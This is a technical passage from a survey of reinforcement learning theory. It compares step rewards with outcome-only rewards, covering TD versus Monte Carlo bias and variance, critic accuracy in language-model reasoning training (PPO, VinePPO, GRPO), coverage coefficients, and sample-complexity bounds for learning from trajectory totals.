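An inaccurate critic biases the policy gradient when λ < 1. When λ = 1, it causes no bias, because the advantage estimate is the full return minus V(s_t), and V(s_t) doesn't depend on the action.

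Schulman and colleagues point out that δ_t equals the reward after shaping with the critic V as the potential. Their estimator therefore shapes the reward by V and then discounts the shaped rewards more steeply, by γλ instead of γ. If V were exact, an action's whole effect would appear in its immediate shaped reward. Later shaped rewards would add only noise to the estimate of that action's effect, and steeper discounting would reduce that noise without losing any of the effect. If V is only roughly right, part of the effect arrives later, and the discount removes some of it along with the noise. The cutoff is at about 1/(1 − γλ) steps, which for γ = 1 is 20 steps with λ = 0.95 and 100 steps with λ = 0.99.

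In experiments with simulated walking robots, values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and λ = 0 gave too much bias. But when a two-legged robot had to learn to stand up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 performed about equally well. These tasks give a reward at every step, so the results are weak evidence about the best λ for an outcome reward.

Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, put the trade-off into a formula. Their learner works in phases. In each phase it collects m new trajectories from every state and replaces each estimate with an average of k-step targets. If Δ_t is the largest value error after phase t, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the bound is

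Δ_t ≤ ((1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)) ε + γ^k Δ_{t−1}

where ε = √(3 log(k/p)/m) and p is the probability that the bound fails. The first term is noise from the k rewards, and it grows with k. The second is the previous error, and a larger k shrinks it faster.

With γ = 0.9, m = 3,000, p = 0.1 and an initial error of 1, the error bound after one phase is about 0.95 for k = 1 and 0.79 for k = 10. It eventually settles at about 0.48 for k = 1 and 0.68 for k = 10. Because a large k reduces error faster at first but a small k ends up more accurate, Kearns and Singh suggest starting with a large k and reducing it. In their simulation with five states in a ring, the learning curves showed the same pattern, and such a schedule did better than every fixed k they tried.

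The bound's numerical values are less reliable. The bound accounts for noise in the rewards but not for randomness in which state the trajectory reaches after k steps. If a state leads with equal probability to a branch worth 10 or one worth −10, a one-step target is very noisy even when the rewards are not, and the actual error can exceed the bound. With an outcome reward, nearly all the noise before the last step comes from this randomness in the state reached.

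### When bootstrapping uses data better

In the table above, the TD learner's critic had a fixed error. Bootstrapping can have a further benefit when the critic learns from the same data. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, measure this benefit exactly for a fixed policy, with a separate estimate for each state and a large amount of data.

In one example, a shop tests 100 versions of a web page. Visitors who click go to a common checkout page, where some of them buy. Monte Carlo learning estimates each version's value from the sales to its own visitors. TD learning multiplies that version's click rate by the purchase rate at checkout, which it estimates from the visitors to all 100 versions. If each version gets 1,000 visitors, 5% click and 10% of those buy, the true value is 0.005 sales per visitor. The typical error is about 0.0022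 for Monte Carlo and 0.0007 for TD.

In general, the ratio of TD's mean squared error to Monte Carlo's approaches what Cheikhi and Russo call the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. This coefficient is a weighted average, over later states, of the fraction of each state's visits that come from trajectories that passed through the starting state first. Later states get more weight if the starting state often leads to them and they contribute more noise. In the shop example, the coefficient is about 0.10. If every later state can be reached only through the starting state, the coefficient is 1 and TD has no advantage.

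The benefit can be larger when comparing two states. In a simulated process with 120 steps and five states at each step, TD's mean squared error was about 5 times smaller than Monte Carlo's for a single state's value, and up to 100 times smaller for the difference between two values. Once trajectories from the two states reach a common state, TD uses the same estimate for the rest of both, so any error in that estimate cancels. TD's error in the difference therefore depends on how soon the trajectories meet, while Monte Carlo's grows with the full horizon.

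These results imply that reward placement can affect TD learning in a second way. In the additive H-step task with step rewards, all trajectories share one state at each step. An end-of-task reward requires the state to include the running total, so two trajectories share a state only if they have made the same number of right choices. TD can therefore pool less of the same data across trajectories.

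A language model's state is the prompt plus all the text written so far, so once two responses differ by a word, they never reach the same state again. With a separate estimate for each state, TD would have no statistical advantage. Any advantage has to come from a neural network that treats different texts as similar, and if it treats them as more similar than they are, the pooling causes bias. The shop faces the same risk if the version of the page affects how likely people are to buy at checkout.

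### Tests with noisy, delayed and sparse rewards

Researchers long expected bootstrapping to do better than Monte Carlo learning when rewards are rare or late. *TD or Not TD* (Amiranashvili et al., 2018) tested this in a three-dimensional maze, where an agent had to find health kits using camera images. The paper compared two versions of Q-learning, one with 5-step targets and one with 20-step targets, against a Monte Carlo method that added up only the rewards over the next 32 steps.

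With a reward of 1 per kit, the Monte Carlo method and the 20-step method performed almost equally well. When the reward was the change in the agent's health, which is noisier, the Monte Carlo method's result changed by less than 1%, while the bootstrapped methods got significantly worse. This is surprising if one considers only the noise in a single target, because noisy rewards should affect full returns more.

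The delay tests also favored Monte Carlo. Delaying each reward by 2 steps reduced performance by 8–12% for the Monte Carlo and 20-step methods and by 30–40% for the 5-step methods. At 32 steps every method failed. One likely reason the 5-step methods lost more at 2 steps is that the network received only the current image and a few measurements, such as health, so its input didn't show that a reward was coming. A bootstrapped target relies on value estimates for those ambiguous states, while a Monte Carlo target uses only the recorded rewards.

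In the sparsest maze, where a human player needed an average of 44 steps to get from one kit to the next, the Monte Carlo method matched 20-step Q-learning even though its targets covered only the next 32 steps. Amiranashvili and colleagues suggest that targets made of real rewards are better for training the part of the network that processes images. When they froze that part and retrained the rest on a combat task, networks scored 32 to 35 if the frozen part had been trained with Monte Carlo targets, compared with 18 to 20 if it had been trained with 20-step Q-learning targets.

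Monte Carlo did much worse when the only reward came at the end of the episode, scoring 43 against 76 for 20-step Q-learning. This is because its targets covered only 32 steps, so most of them contained no reward. The study therefore shows that real rewards over a moderate window can work as well as bootstrapping when enough of the reward falls inside the window, but not that full returns suit outcome rewards. Lengthening the window or the bootstrapped targets much further made results worse.

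Some later methods combine the two targets. In *Monte Carlo Augmented Actor-Critic for Sparse Reward Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wilcox, Dedieu and colleagues (2022) start with recorded demonstrations of a task and train the critic on the larger of the TD target and the Monte Carlo return. Early in training, the TD target is usually too low on successful trajectories because the value estimates for early states do not yet reflect the reward. Using the larger target sped up learning across five simulated control tasks. In a task where outcomes depend heavily on chance, however, it would also make the critic too optimistic about actions that happened to turn out well.

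### Redistributing a delayed reward

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, uses full returns to construct step rewards. It trains a recurrent neural network to predict the final return at each step of a trajectory from the steps so far. The change in the prediction at each step becomes the reward for that step. If the agent picks up a key and the predicted return rises from 20 to 60, the reward for that step is 40. A correction at the end adds any difference between the actual return and the final prediction, so the rewards still add up to the actual return.

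Successive predictions share many of their errors, which cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. But later states often contain a record of earlier achievements, so the network could learn to predict the return from the last state alone and give the earlier actions no credit. To discourage this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues feed the network the differences between successive states.

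Redistribution doesn't change the total reward, so a learner that added up all the redistributed rewards would gain almost nothing. The benefit comes from using mainly the immediate redistributed reward and ignoring most of what follows, much as a low λ does. How well this works depends on how accurate the predictions are.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best expected return on three small artificial tasks. In one, the agent received a large reward at the end for defusing a bomb, but a small penalty for each step towards it. RUDDER learned significantly faster than TD(λ) on all three tasks, and significantly faster than Monte Carlo learning on the two where they compared them. Its lead grew rapidly as the reward delay increased. The tasks were designed to expose the weaknesses of the other methods, so the results are better evidence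 that the mechanism works than of how often it would help.

The results on 52 Atari games were more modest. Adding RUDDER to a standard policy-gradient method sped up learning on 32 games and raised final scores on 29, while the unmodified method scored higher on the other 23. With three runs per game, this is weak evidence of a general benefit. The improvements were clearer on four games chosen for their long delays, including Bowling. The extra network also takes time to train, works less well on very long sequences, and can create misleading rewards when its predictions are wrong.

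### Critics for long reasoning

A language model that solves maths problems usually gets a single reward at the end, based on whether its answer is correct. Each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. It trains a critic to estimate the chance of success from every partial response.

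Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, checked how accurate such critics were. They had a 7-billion-parameter model finish each of its own partial solutions 256 times and used the success rate as the true value. Because each outcome is 0 or 1, the standard error of this rate is at most about 0.03.

PPO's critic scored well on the usual measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in returns. But for most of training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. A critic can explain most of the variance by telling easy problems from hard ones, while choosing between steps of the same solution requires detecting much smaller differences. The critic's errors also grew as solutions got longer, perhaps because early steps resembled the training data more closely.

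Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with fresh Monte Carlo estimates. They had the model finish the solution nine times from each intermediate step and used the average result as that step's value. About 70–90% of the estimates were within 0.05 of the true value, compared with at most 65% for PPO's critic. With nine samples, no estimate can fall within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, so most of the accurate estimates must have come from steps where success or failure was already nearly certain. The extra sampling made each update up to five times slower, but the method reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 to 3 times sooner.

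These older experiments used small models and fairly short solutions. Training on longer reasoning made the critic's problems worse. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that ordinary PPO made a 32-billion-parameter model write shorter and shorter responses and lose accuracy. They identified two causes.

Engineers often initialize the critic from a reward model trained to score finished responses. Such a model tends to give incomplete responses low scores, so the critic's estimates rise as a response gets longer. This makes the TD residuals positive, and early tokens look better than they are. Yuan and colleagues fixed this by first training the critic on full returns while keeping the policy frozen.

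The other cause is λ = 0.95, a common default. With an outcome reward, the direct weight of the final result shrinks by 5% for every token between it and the token being trained. After 100 tokens it is about 0.6%, and after 1,000 it is effectively zero. The result can still affect early tokens through the critic's estimates for later ones, but only through the long chain of residuals described in the previous section. The solution was to train the critic with λ = 1 and keep λ = 0.95 for the policy.

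On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), ordinary PPO scored 5.6%. Pretraining the critic raised this to 29.4%, and using separate values of λ raised it to 41.9%. Full returns were not best for the policy, however. With the critic trained on full returns in every case, the results were:

| λ for the policy | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
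| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 (full return) | 29.4% |

A critic can average out noise in its targets over many examples, but noise in the advantage directly disturbs the policy update. Yuan and colleagues also argue that an arbitrary critic adds no bias to the policy update, which holds only at λ = 1. At lower values, the critic's estimates for later states remain in the target, as Schulman and colleagues showed. The table suggests that the bias was worth accepting for this critic.

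A fixed λ also sets the same cutoff in tokens for short and very long answers. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes seven changes to PPO. One of them, according to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), is to adjust λ to the length of the response. With these changes, the critic-based method scored higher on the 2024 AIME than leading methods without a critic.

### Using a group average instead

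Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25. Before dividing by the standard deviation, every token in a correct response gets an advantage of 0.75, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the group provides no signal.

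The group average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value of the prompt alone, so it avoids the critic's errors about partial responses, but it doesn't distinguish a crucial step from an irrelevant one in the same response. It also saves memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that training a separate critic for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 gigabytes.

Potential-based shaping has no effect on GRPO. All the responses in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping changes each total reward by the same −Φ(prompt), which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group average. Step rewards can help GRPO only if they change the ranking of whole responses or if engineers modify the method to treat steps separately.

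Subtracting an average matters more in current training systems than the basic theory suggests. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, study training where a slightly different version of the model writes the responses. Engineers correct for this by weighting each token or response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions, and they often cap the ratio to limit noise. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average policy update when the ratio is uncapped, but it does when the ratio is capped, unless the algorithm also subtracts an average. Even then, capping the ratio for each token can introduce bias.

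This correction becomes difficult in long agent tasks, in which a model repeatedly writes text, uses tools and reads the results. A single ratio for the whole response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a product of about 21,000, so a few responses can dominate an update. Using a separate ratio for each token avoids this, but optimizes only an approximation of the original objective. Dropping the critic therefore doesn't remove every error that accumulates over the horizon.

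Han and Hu still say that a value function over partial responses is often difficult to estimate, but their work is theoretical and doesn't measure critics in agent tasks. The accuracy figures from *VinePPO* may not hold for those tasks, which can be far longer than a maths solution. *VinePPO*'s remedy is also harder to apply there. Restarting a maths solution from the middle only requires giving the model the text so far, but restarting an agent's task can require restoring files, databases and websites to their earlier state.

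## From error on the training data to error in the chosen policy

An agent uses its value estimates to choose actions, so the error that matters is how much less reward its policy earns than the best policy. Engineers usually measure a critic's error as an average over the training data. But the new policy may spend most of its time in states that are rare in those data, where a critic that is accurate on average can be badly wrong. Researchers long assumed that this problem is much worse for a learner trained only on final outcomes than for one trained on a reward at every step.

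### If every estimate is close

The simplest guarantees assume that no estimate is off by more than ε in any state. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) bounds the loss of greedy policies, which always take the action the estimates rate highest. If the agent estimates Q∗, its loss from any state is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If it estimates V∗ and knows the rewards and transition probabilities, the loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

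Suppose the greedy agent takes action b when action a is best. Its estimate for b must be at least as high as its estimate for a. Each estimate is off by at most ε, so b is worse than a by at most 2ε. The agent can lose this much at every step. With discounting, the steps have a total weight of 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Without discounting, the total loss over H steps is at most 2εH.

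In the earlier additive example with H = 20, errors of 0.03 were enough to make the agent choose wrongly. If it chooses wrongly at every step, it loses the whole reward of 1, which is close to the bound of 2 × 0.03 × 20 = 1.2.

If the agent also estimates the rewards, with errors of up to α, the bound for V∗ rises by 2α/(1 − γ). This term allows for an error at every step, which can happen when per-step rewards are learned. If the only reward comes at the end of the task, its error is counted only once.

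Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss doesn't always mean the agent nearly succeeded. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 400 steps away, and γ = 0.99. At the start, reaching the goal is worth about 0.018, so a policy that never gets there loses only that much.

A weaker guarantee applies when engineers know only how well each round of training went. In approximate value iteration, the learner repeatedly computes a target for each state from its current estimates and fits a new function to those targets. If the fit in every round is within ε of the exact target, the loss eventually falls to at most

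2γε/(1 − γ)²

The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because errors carry over from each round to the next, so the final estimates can be off by as much as ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, value estimates that are all within 0.01 of V∗ guarantee a loss below 2. If only the fit in each round is within 0.01, the bound on the loss rises to 198. That bound is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because no policy can then lose more than 100.

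### Average error depends on where the policy goes

Even the assumption behind these bounds is hard to meet, because training minimises an average error, not the largest one. Suppose the data contain 10,000 equally common states, and the critic is exact in all of them except one, whose value is too high by 1. The root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but a greedy agent heads for states with high estimated values, so it may go straight to the overestimated one.

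*Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (Munos, 2003) therefore replaced the largest error with an average squared error, which is what most fitting methods minimise. Such a bound must relate the error on the data to the error in the states the policy visits. This is usually done with a concentrability coefficient C, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the policy visits a state to how often the data do. The mean squared error under the policy is then at most C times the mean squared error on the data. In the example, a policy that always ends up in the bad state visits it 10,000 times as often as the data do. The root-mean-square error can then be as large as √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, which is the error in that state.

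Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, put this into a full guarantee. For squared errors it has the form

expected loss ≤ (2γ/(1 − γ)²) × √C × d + sampling error

The sampling error shrinks with more data, but the term d, which Munos and Szepesvári call the inherent Bellman error, does not. It measures how badly the chosen class of functions can fit the targets computed from one of its own members. This can be a serious problem even if the class contains V∗ exactly, and they cite two counterexamples from the 1990s in which the estimates diverged under that condition.

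Their C is a weighted average of the largest ratios after one step, two steps and so on, for any sequence of policies. It stays finite in an endless task if these ratios grow by a factor of less than 1/γ per step, or about 1% for γ = 0.99. Randomness in the environment helps limit the ratios because it spreads every policy over many states, so no policy can concentrate on a rare one. A deterministic task, such as writing a proof line by line, lacks this randomness, and a policy can reach the same rare state every time.

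In *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010) replaced the largest ratio in the coefficient with the square root of the average squared ratio, so a state with a huge ratio matters little if it is very rare in the data. For a policy that drifts to one end of a chain of 1,000 states, with data spread evenly, the old coefficient approaches 1,000 and the new one approaches about 32. They also showed that the effect of errors in early rounds of training fades exponentially, so it makes sense to save the largest samples and the most powerful function approximators for the last rounds.

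Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simpler version that counts data directly. To keep the loss within a fraction ε of the largest possible value, fitted Q-iteration needs a number of transitions proportional to

C × log(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

where |F| is the number of candidate value functions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The candidates must satisfy a condition called completeness: for every function in the class, the targets computed from it must also be in the class. Completeness is awkward because a larger class can violate it when a smaller one didn't.

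Many of these results require C to cover every policy, including terrible ones. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) criticizes this requirement using an example with two actions. If the data contain the good action 99.9% of the time, finding a good policy should be easy, but the policy that always takes the bad action has a ratio of 1,000, so C is at least 1,000. The requirement has some justification, since a learner with only a few samples of the bad action may overrate it and choose it. Later methods use pessimism, which means assuming low values for whatever the data rarely show, so they need the data to cover only one good policy.

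The definition of C doesn't include the reward, so a designer can move reward from one step to another without changing coverage, as long as the states stay the same. The inherent Bellman error can still change, because a given network may fit one set of targets better than another.

### Covering each step or covering whole trajectories

The coefficient can count visits to single steps or to complete trajectories. Jia and colleagues define both. Write d^π(s, a) for the probability that policy π is in state s at a given step and takes action a, d^π(τ) for the probability that it produces the whole trajectory τ, and π_off for the policy that collected the data. Then

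C_sa = the largest value of d^π(s, a) / d^π_off(s, a), over all steps, states and actions

C_traj = the largest value of d^π(τ) / d^π_off(τ), over all trajectories

C_sa cannot exceed C_traj. The probability of a state-action pair is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through it, and a ratio of two sums can't be larger than the largest ratio between their terms.

In the additive task of H right choices, the state is the step number. Suppose the data come from a policy that flips a fair coin at each step, while the target policy always takes the right action. The target policy is then twice as likely as the data policy to take the right action at each step, so C_sa = 2. The perfect trajectory has probability 1 under the target policy and 2^−H under the data policy, so C_traj = 2^H, which is 1,048,576 when H = 20. Using the average squared ratio of Farahmand and colleagues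 instead reduces C_sa to about 1.4 and C_traj to 1,024, but C_traj still grows exponentially with H.

The gap between C_sa and C_traj is much smaller when the data are good, but it still grows with the number of steps. If the data policy picks the right action with probability 0.95 at each step, C_sa is about 1.05, while C_traj is about 2.8 at 20 steps and about 800 million at 400 steps.

With step labels, C_sa is enough to bound the error in the chosen policy. The learner can fit the reward for each state and action directly, so the error at each step is small on the training data, and it grows by at most a factor of C_sa when the policy changes.

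The analysis of outcome labels seemed to require C_traj. Suppose a learner fits step rewards so that their sums match the recorded totals, and let f be the fitted reward minus the true reward at each step. A good fit makes the sum of f small on the trajectories in the data, but it doesn't obviously make f small at each step, because an error of +0.3 at one step can cancel an error of −0.3 at another. A new policy might combine the steps differently, and the errors would then no longer cancel. The safe assumption was therefore that the data must cover each complete trajectory of the new policy.

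### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues prove that the data don't need to cover complete trajectories. Their method splits the data in half. On the first half, it uses least squares to choose the step-reward function r̂ that minimises

the sum over trajectories of ( r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − recorded total )²

It then labels every step in the second half with r̂ and passes the result to any offline algorithm that expects step rewards.

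The proof rests on what they call the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. Up to a constant,

average of f(τ)² under the new policy ≤ H³ × C_sa × average of f(τ)² on the data

where f(τ) is the sum of f along the trajectory. The horizon enters as a power, and the exponential coefficient is gone.

The first idea in the proof is that errors can cancel only in a limited way. In a Markov process, what happens before a state and what happens after it are independent, given the state. Suppose that the data policy visits a state often, that half the routes into it have a total error of +0.3 and half have −0.3, and that the same holds for the routes out. The data will then contain every combination, so a quarter of the trajectories through the state will have an error of +0.6 and another quarter −0.6, and the fit will be visibly bad. For the totals to fit well, nearly all routes into the state must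 have about the same error, say +0.3, and nearly all routes out must have about −0.3.

Each well-visited state therefore has its own accumulated error, summed over the steps leading to it. The error at a single step is roughly the accumulated error at the next state minus that at the current one. This is potential-based shaping again, with the accumulated error as the potential. The fitted rewards may be quite wrong at each step, but the errors telescope along any path through well-visited states, including paths absent from the data.

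The second idea deals with the remaining states, where the accumulated error varies from one route to another. The data policy can't visit these states often, or the totals would fit badly. At any one step, the new policy visits them at most C_sa times as often as the data policy does. Adding up this risk over the steps multiplies it by H. Accounting for the change of policy one step at a time avoids the product of H ratios that makes C_traj exponential. The other two factors of H in the lemma come from small leftover errors, which can add up over H steps and are then squared.

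For the value of a policy, the resulting bound is, up to a constant,

| value under r̂ − true value | ≤ H^(3/2) × √( C_sa × log(|R|/δ) / n )

where n is the number of trajectories, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and totals lie between 0 and 1. The final policy's shortfall is at most the error of the offline algorithm plus a term of the same form, with C_sa now covering every policy that the algorithm might choose. With a pessimistic algorithm that fits a separate reward model for each policy, covering the best policy is enough.

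The H-step task shows both how well the idea works and how loose the bound is. In the additive version with coin-flip data, a direct calculation shows that, for the policy that is right every time, the squared error is at most H + 1 times the squared error on the data, or 21 times when H = 20. The lemma gives a factor of H³ × C_sa = 16,000, which the proof's constant of 7,425 raises to about 119 million. That is worse than the trajectory coefficient of about one million, and the lemma gives the smaller number only from H = 29 onwards. The lemma is therefore useful for understanding how the need for data grows in long tasks, but too loose for deciding how much data to collect. Jia and colleagues leave removing unnecessary powers of H to future work.

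Jia and colleagues extend the result to preference data, in which a person compares two trajectories and the chance of preferring one depends on the difference between their total rewards. The bound then also contains the factor V·e^(2V), where V is the range of possible totals. This factor is about 7 for V = 1 and nearly 5 billion for V = 10. They attribute the exponential to the standard model of how people make such choices, not to their proof.

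### Outcomes that are not sums

The argument holds only if the outcome is a sum of step rewards and the class of candidate reward functions contains the true one. In the all-or-nothing task, the outcome is a product. Suppose a learner ignores this and fits a separate reward for each action at each step, with unlimited coin-flip data. The best fit predicts a total of about 0.00002 for a perfect run, whose true outcome is 1. Its mean squared error on the data is only about one millionth, because perfect runs are rare. The trajectory coefficient isn't pessimistic at all for this kind of error.

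The fitted rewards favor the right action at each step by about two millionths. The learner needs at least one successful trajectory to detect this. A sample of 10,000 random trajectories has about a 1% chance of containing one, and without one every total is 0.

Adding a flag for whether the agent has slipped makes the outcome a sum again, with a reward of 1 for a right last action and a clean record. But the flag also changes the coverage. A random policy reaches the last step with a clean record and then acts correctly only once in 2^20 runs, so C_sa rises from 2 to 1,048,576. The same happens in the additive task if the designer gives all the reward at the end and adds the running total to the state:

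| What the state contains | C_sa at H = 20 | C_traj at H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Step number | 2 | 1,048,576 |
| Step number and whether the agent has slipped | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Step number and running total | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| All earlier actions | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

For the additive task, then, keeping the small state and treating the total as a label for the whole trajectory is better than treating it as a reward at the last step.

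### Data pooled from different policies

The proof also assumes that the data come from a single policy that chooses actions based only on the current state. Real datasets often mix data from people or models of different ability, which can break the independence the proof needs.

Suppose half the trajectories in the additive task come from an expert who is always right and half from a novice who is always wrong. The totals are 1 and 0. A reward function that gives 1 for a right first action and nothing afterwards fits these data perfectly. A policy that is right at the first step and wrong at the other 19 scores 1 under the fitted rewards, but its true score is 0.05. Every action it takes appears in half the data, so C_sa is still only 2. The lemma doesn't apply, because the first action in this dataset determines all the others.

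This problem would not arise with step labels, because the data would show the reward for each action at each step. Low state-action coverage coefficients are therefore not enough to justify replacing step labels with totals. The replacement also requires checking that good and bad steps occur in varied combinations.

### When trajectories never share a state

The routes into and out of a state can mix only if different trajectories pass through that state. Texts written token by token never share a state once they differ. The state just before the last token, together with the last action, makes up the whole trajectory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting C_sa essentially reduces to C_traj, so the exponential improvement disappears.

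The numbers can be enormous even for data that look good. If the target policy always picks a token that the data policy picks with probability 0.9, the ratio after 1,000 tokens is about 6 × 10^45. The standard guarantee for step labels also depends on C_sa, so it is then as useless as the one for outcome labels. Jia and colleagues begin with the debate over step-by-step supervision of language models, but their result that outcome labels are nearly as good has little bearing on token-level training. It is more relevant to tasks such as robotics, where different routes can lead to the same position.

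Better data can't always solve this. Chen and Jiang consider a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different leaf, and only the leaves give rewards. Each leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one leaf where the probability is slightly higher. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million leaves. For any distribution of the data, at least one leaf gets no more than a millionth of it, so the coefficient that covers all policies is at least about a million. A learner that chooses its own actions does no better, because it still has to find the one slightly better leaf among a million.

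This difficulty comes from the labels as well as the tree. If a teacher who knew the best leaf marked each move as leading towards it or away from it, the learner could find that leaf with about 20 marks, even though the tree and its coverage coefficient would be unchanged. A large coefficient means that a particular guarantee fails, but it doesn't mean that step labels and outcome labels are equally uninformative.

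It also doesn't show that learning from text must fail. Both coefficients treat two states as unrelated unless they are identical, while a neural network can apply what it learned in one state to another. For this reason, Chen and Jiang suggest including the class of value functions in the definition. They also show that a huge number of possible observations need not be a problem when a few hidden situations produce them. For an agent that sees camera images of a 25-by-25 grid and has four actions, some data distribution has a coefficient of at most 2,500, however many images are possible.

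Text may have a similar structure. Two proofs that have established the same facts in different words are in much the same position, and a scorer that treated them alike could use data from one to score the other. Its summary of the text would have to include everything that affects later steps. A scorer that judges each line separately will encounter many similar lines across proofs, but it can't detect when a line relies on an assumption that an earlier line ruled out.

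## What it costs to see only the final outcome

Jia and colleagues proved that a learner can sometimes use total rewards instead of step labels without needing data that covers whole trajectories. It may still need more data than a learner that sees every step. How much more depends mainly on how the steps combine into the outcome and how the outcome is labeled. If the label is a noisy sum, the known increase is a power of H. If the outcome is a product, or if the most informative parts of the step rewards cancel in the sum, the increase can be exponential.

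### Sums learned from fixed data

In the additive case that Ren and Xie study, the total can reach H, and each trajectory's label lies between 0 and H and equals the true total on average. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best using about

H⁴ × C_sa / ε²

trajectories, where C_sa has to cover only the best policy. They also prove that some problems with C_sa = 2 require on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, whatever the algorithm. For learners with step labels, they cite a 2021 lower bound of H³/ε². On the unit-total scale, these figures become H²/ε² and H/ε². With H = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 40,000 trajectories against 2,000, ignoring constants.

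The algorithm, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), starts with a policy that acts at random and then repeats two operations. First, it picks a critic f and a step-reward function r together, from fixed sets of candidates, so as to minimise

(how much higher f rates the current policy's actions than the recorded ones) + β × (Bellman error of f under r) + β × (squared gap between the totals under r and the labels)

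The last two terms keep f consistent with r, and r consistent with the labels. The first term makes the choice pessimistic. Many pairs of f and r fit the data about equally well, and OPAC uses the pair least favorable to its current policy. It then multiplies the probability of each action by exp(f/η), where η controls the size of the change, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After K rounds, OPAC picks one of its K policies at random and follows it for the whole task.

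The candidate rewards must include the true one, and the critics must satisfy completeness for every candidate reward. If the critics approximate the required values with a root-mean-square error of e, the guarantee weakens by roughly (√(H × C_sa) + H) × e. With H = 20 and C_sa = 2, this is about 26e.

### The noise in the label

The hard case in the lower bound is the additive H-step task with a smaller difference between the average rewards of the right and wrong actions. There are H states in a row, and both actions lead to the next state. At each step, one action has an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, and the learner isn't told which is which. The data come from coin flips. Since there is nothing to learn about the transitions, Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H to compressing H rewards into one number.

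Their proof suggests that noise is a large part of the explanation. In the hard case, the label is always either 0 or H, and the probability of H is the true total divided by H. These labels average to the true total, but their standard deviation is about H/2, which is 10 when H = 20. If the noise came only from independent errors with a standard deviation of about 0.5 at each of the 20 steps, the total would have a standard deviation of about 2.2.

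The learner can compare the two actions at one step by comparing the average labels of the trajectories that took each action. With n trajectories and label noise of standard deviation σ, the error in this comparison is about 2σ/√n, so the learner can't reliably detect a difference Δ between the actions that is smaller than that. Choosing wrongly at all H steps gives a shortfall of HΔ, which by this rough calculation could be about 2Hσ/√n.

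| What the learner sees | Noise σ | Trajectories needed on this chain | Possible shortfall for H = 20 and n = 40,000, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A noisy mark for each step | 0.5 | H²/ε² | 0.1 |
| The sum of those marks | 0.5√H | H³/ε² | 0.45 |
| Either 0 or H | 0.5H | H⁴/ε² | 2 |

With summed step noise, the requirement falls from H⁴ to H³. Using this smaller noise in Ren and Xie's proof also gives H³. The general lower bound for step labels has the same power, so the two lower bounds no longer show a gap. But on this chain step labels need only H²/ε², still a factor of H fewer. If the labels have no noise, each trajectory gives an exact linear equation, and with H = 20 a few dozen varied trajectories are enough to find the 21 unknowns.

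The upper and lower bounds are also further apart than their exponents suggest, because the upper bound includes a factor of log |R|, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The chain has 2^H candidates, so this factor is about 0.7H.

Other researchers have studied feedback between the two extremes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each episode into m equal segments and give the learner one noisy total per segment, so m = H gives step labels and m = 1 gives an outcome label. They assume each step contributes independent noise and find that the best achievable regret (the total shortfall over all K episodes) hardly depends on m. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend this to large state spaces where rewards and transitions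 are linear in d known features. When the learner knows the transitions, the regret is on the order of d√(HK) for any m. More segments provide more labels, but each label covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel.

This result is about the worst case. Labelling every step separates the unknowns on the chain, but not in the hard case that Liu and colleagues construct, where the reward for a single action is already a sum of d − 1 unknown contributions. The result also assumes that the reward function stays the same from one episode to the next. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) proves that when an adversary can change the losses between episodes, a learner that sees only totals must have regret of order H²√(SAK), with S states and A actions.

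### Thumbs up or thumbs down

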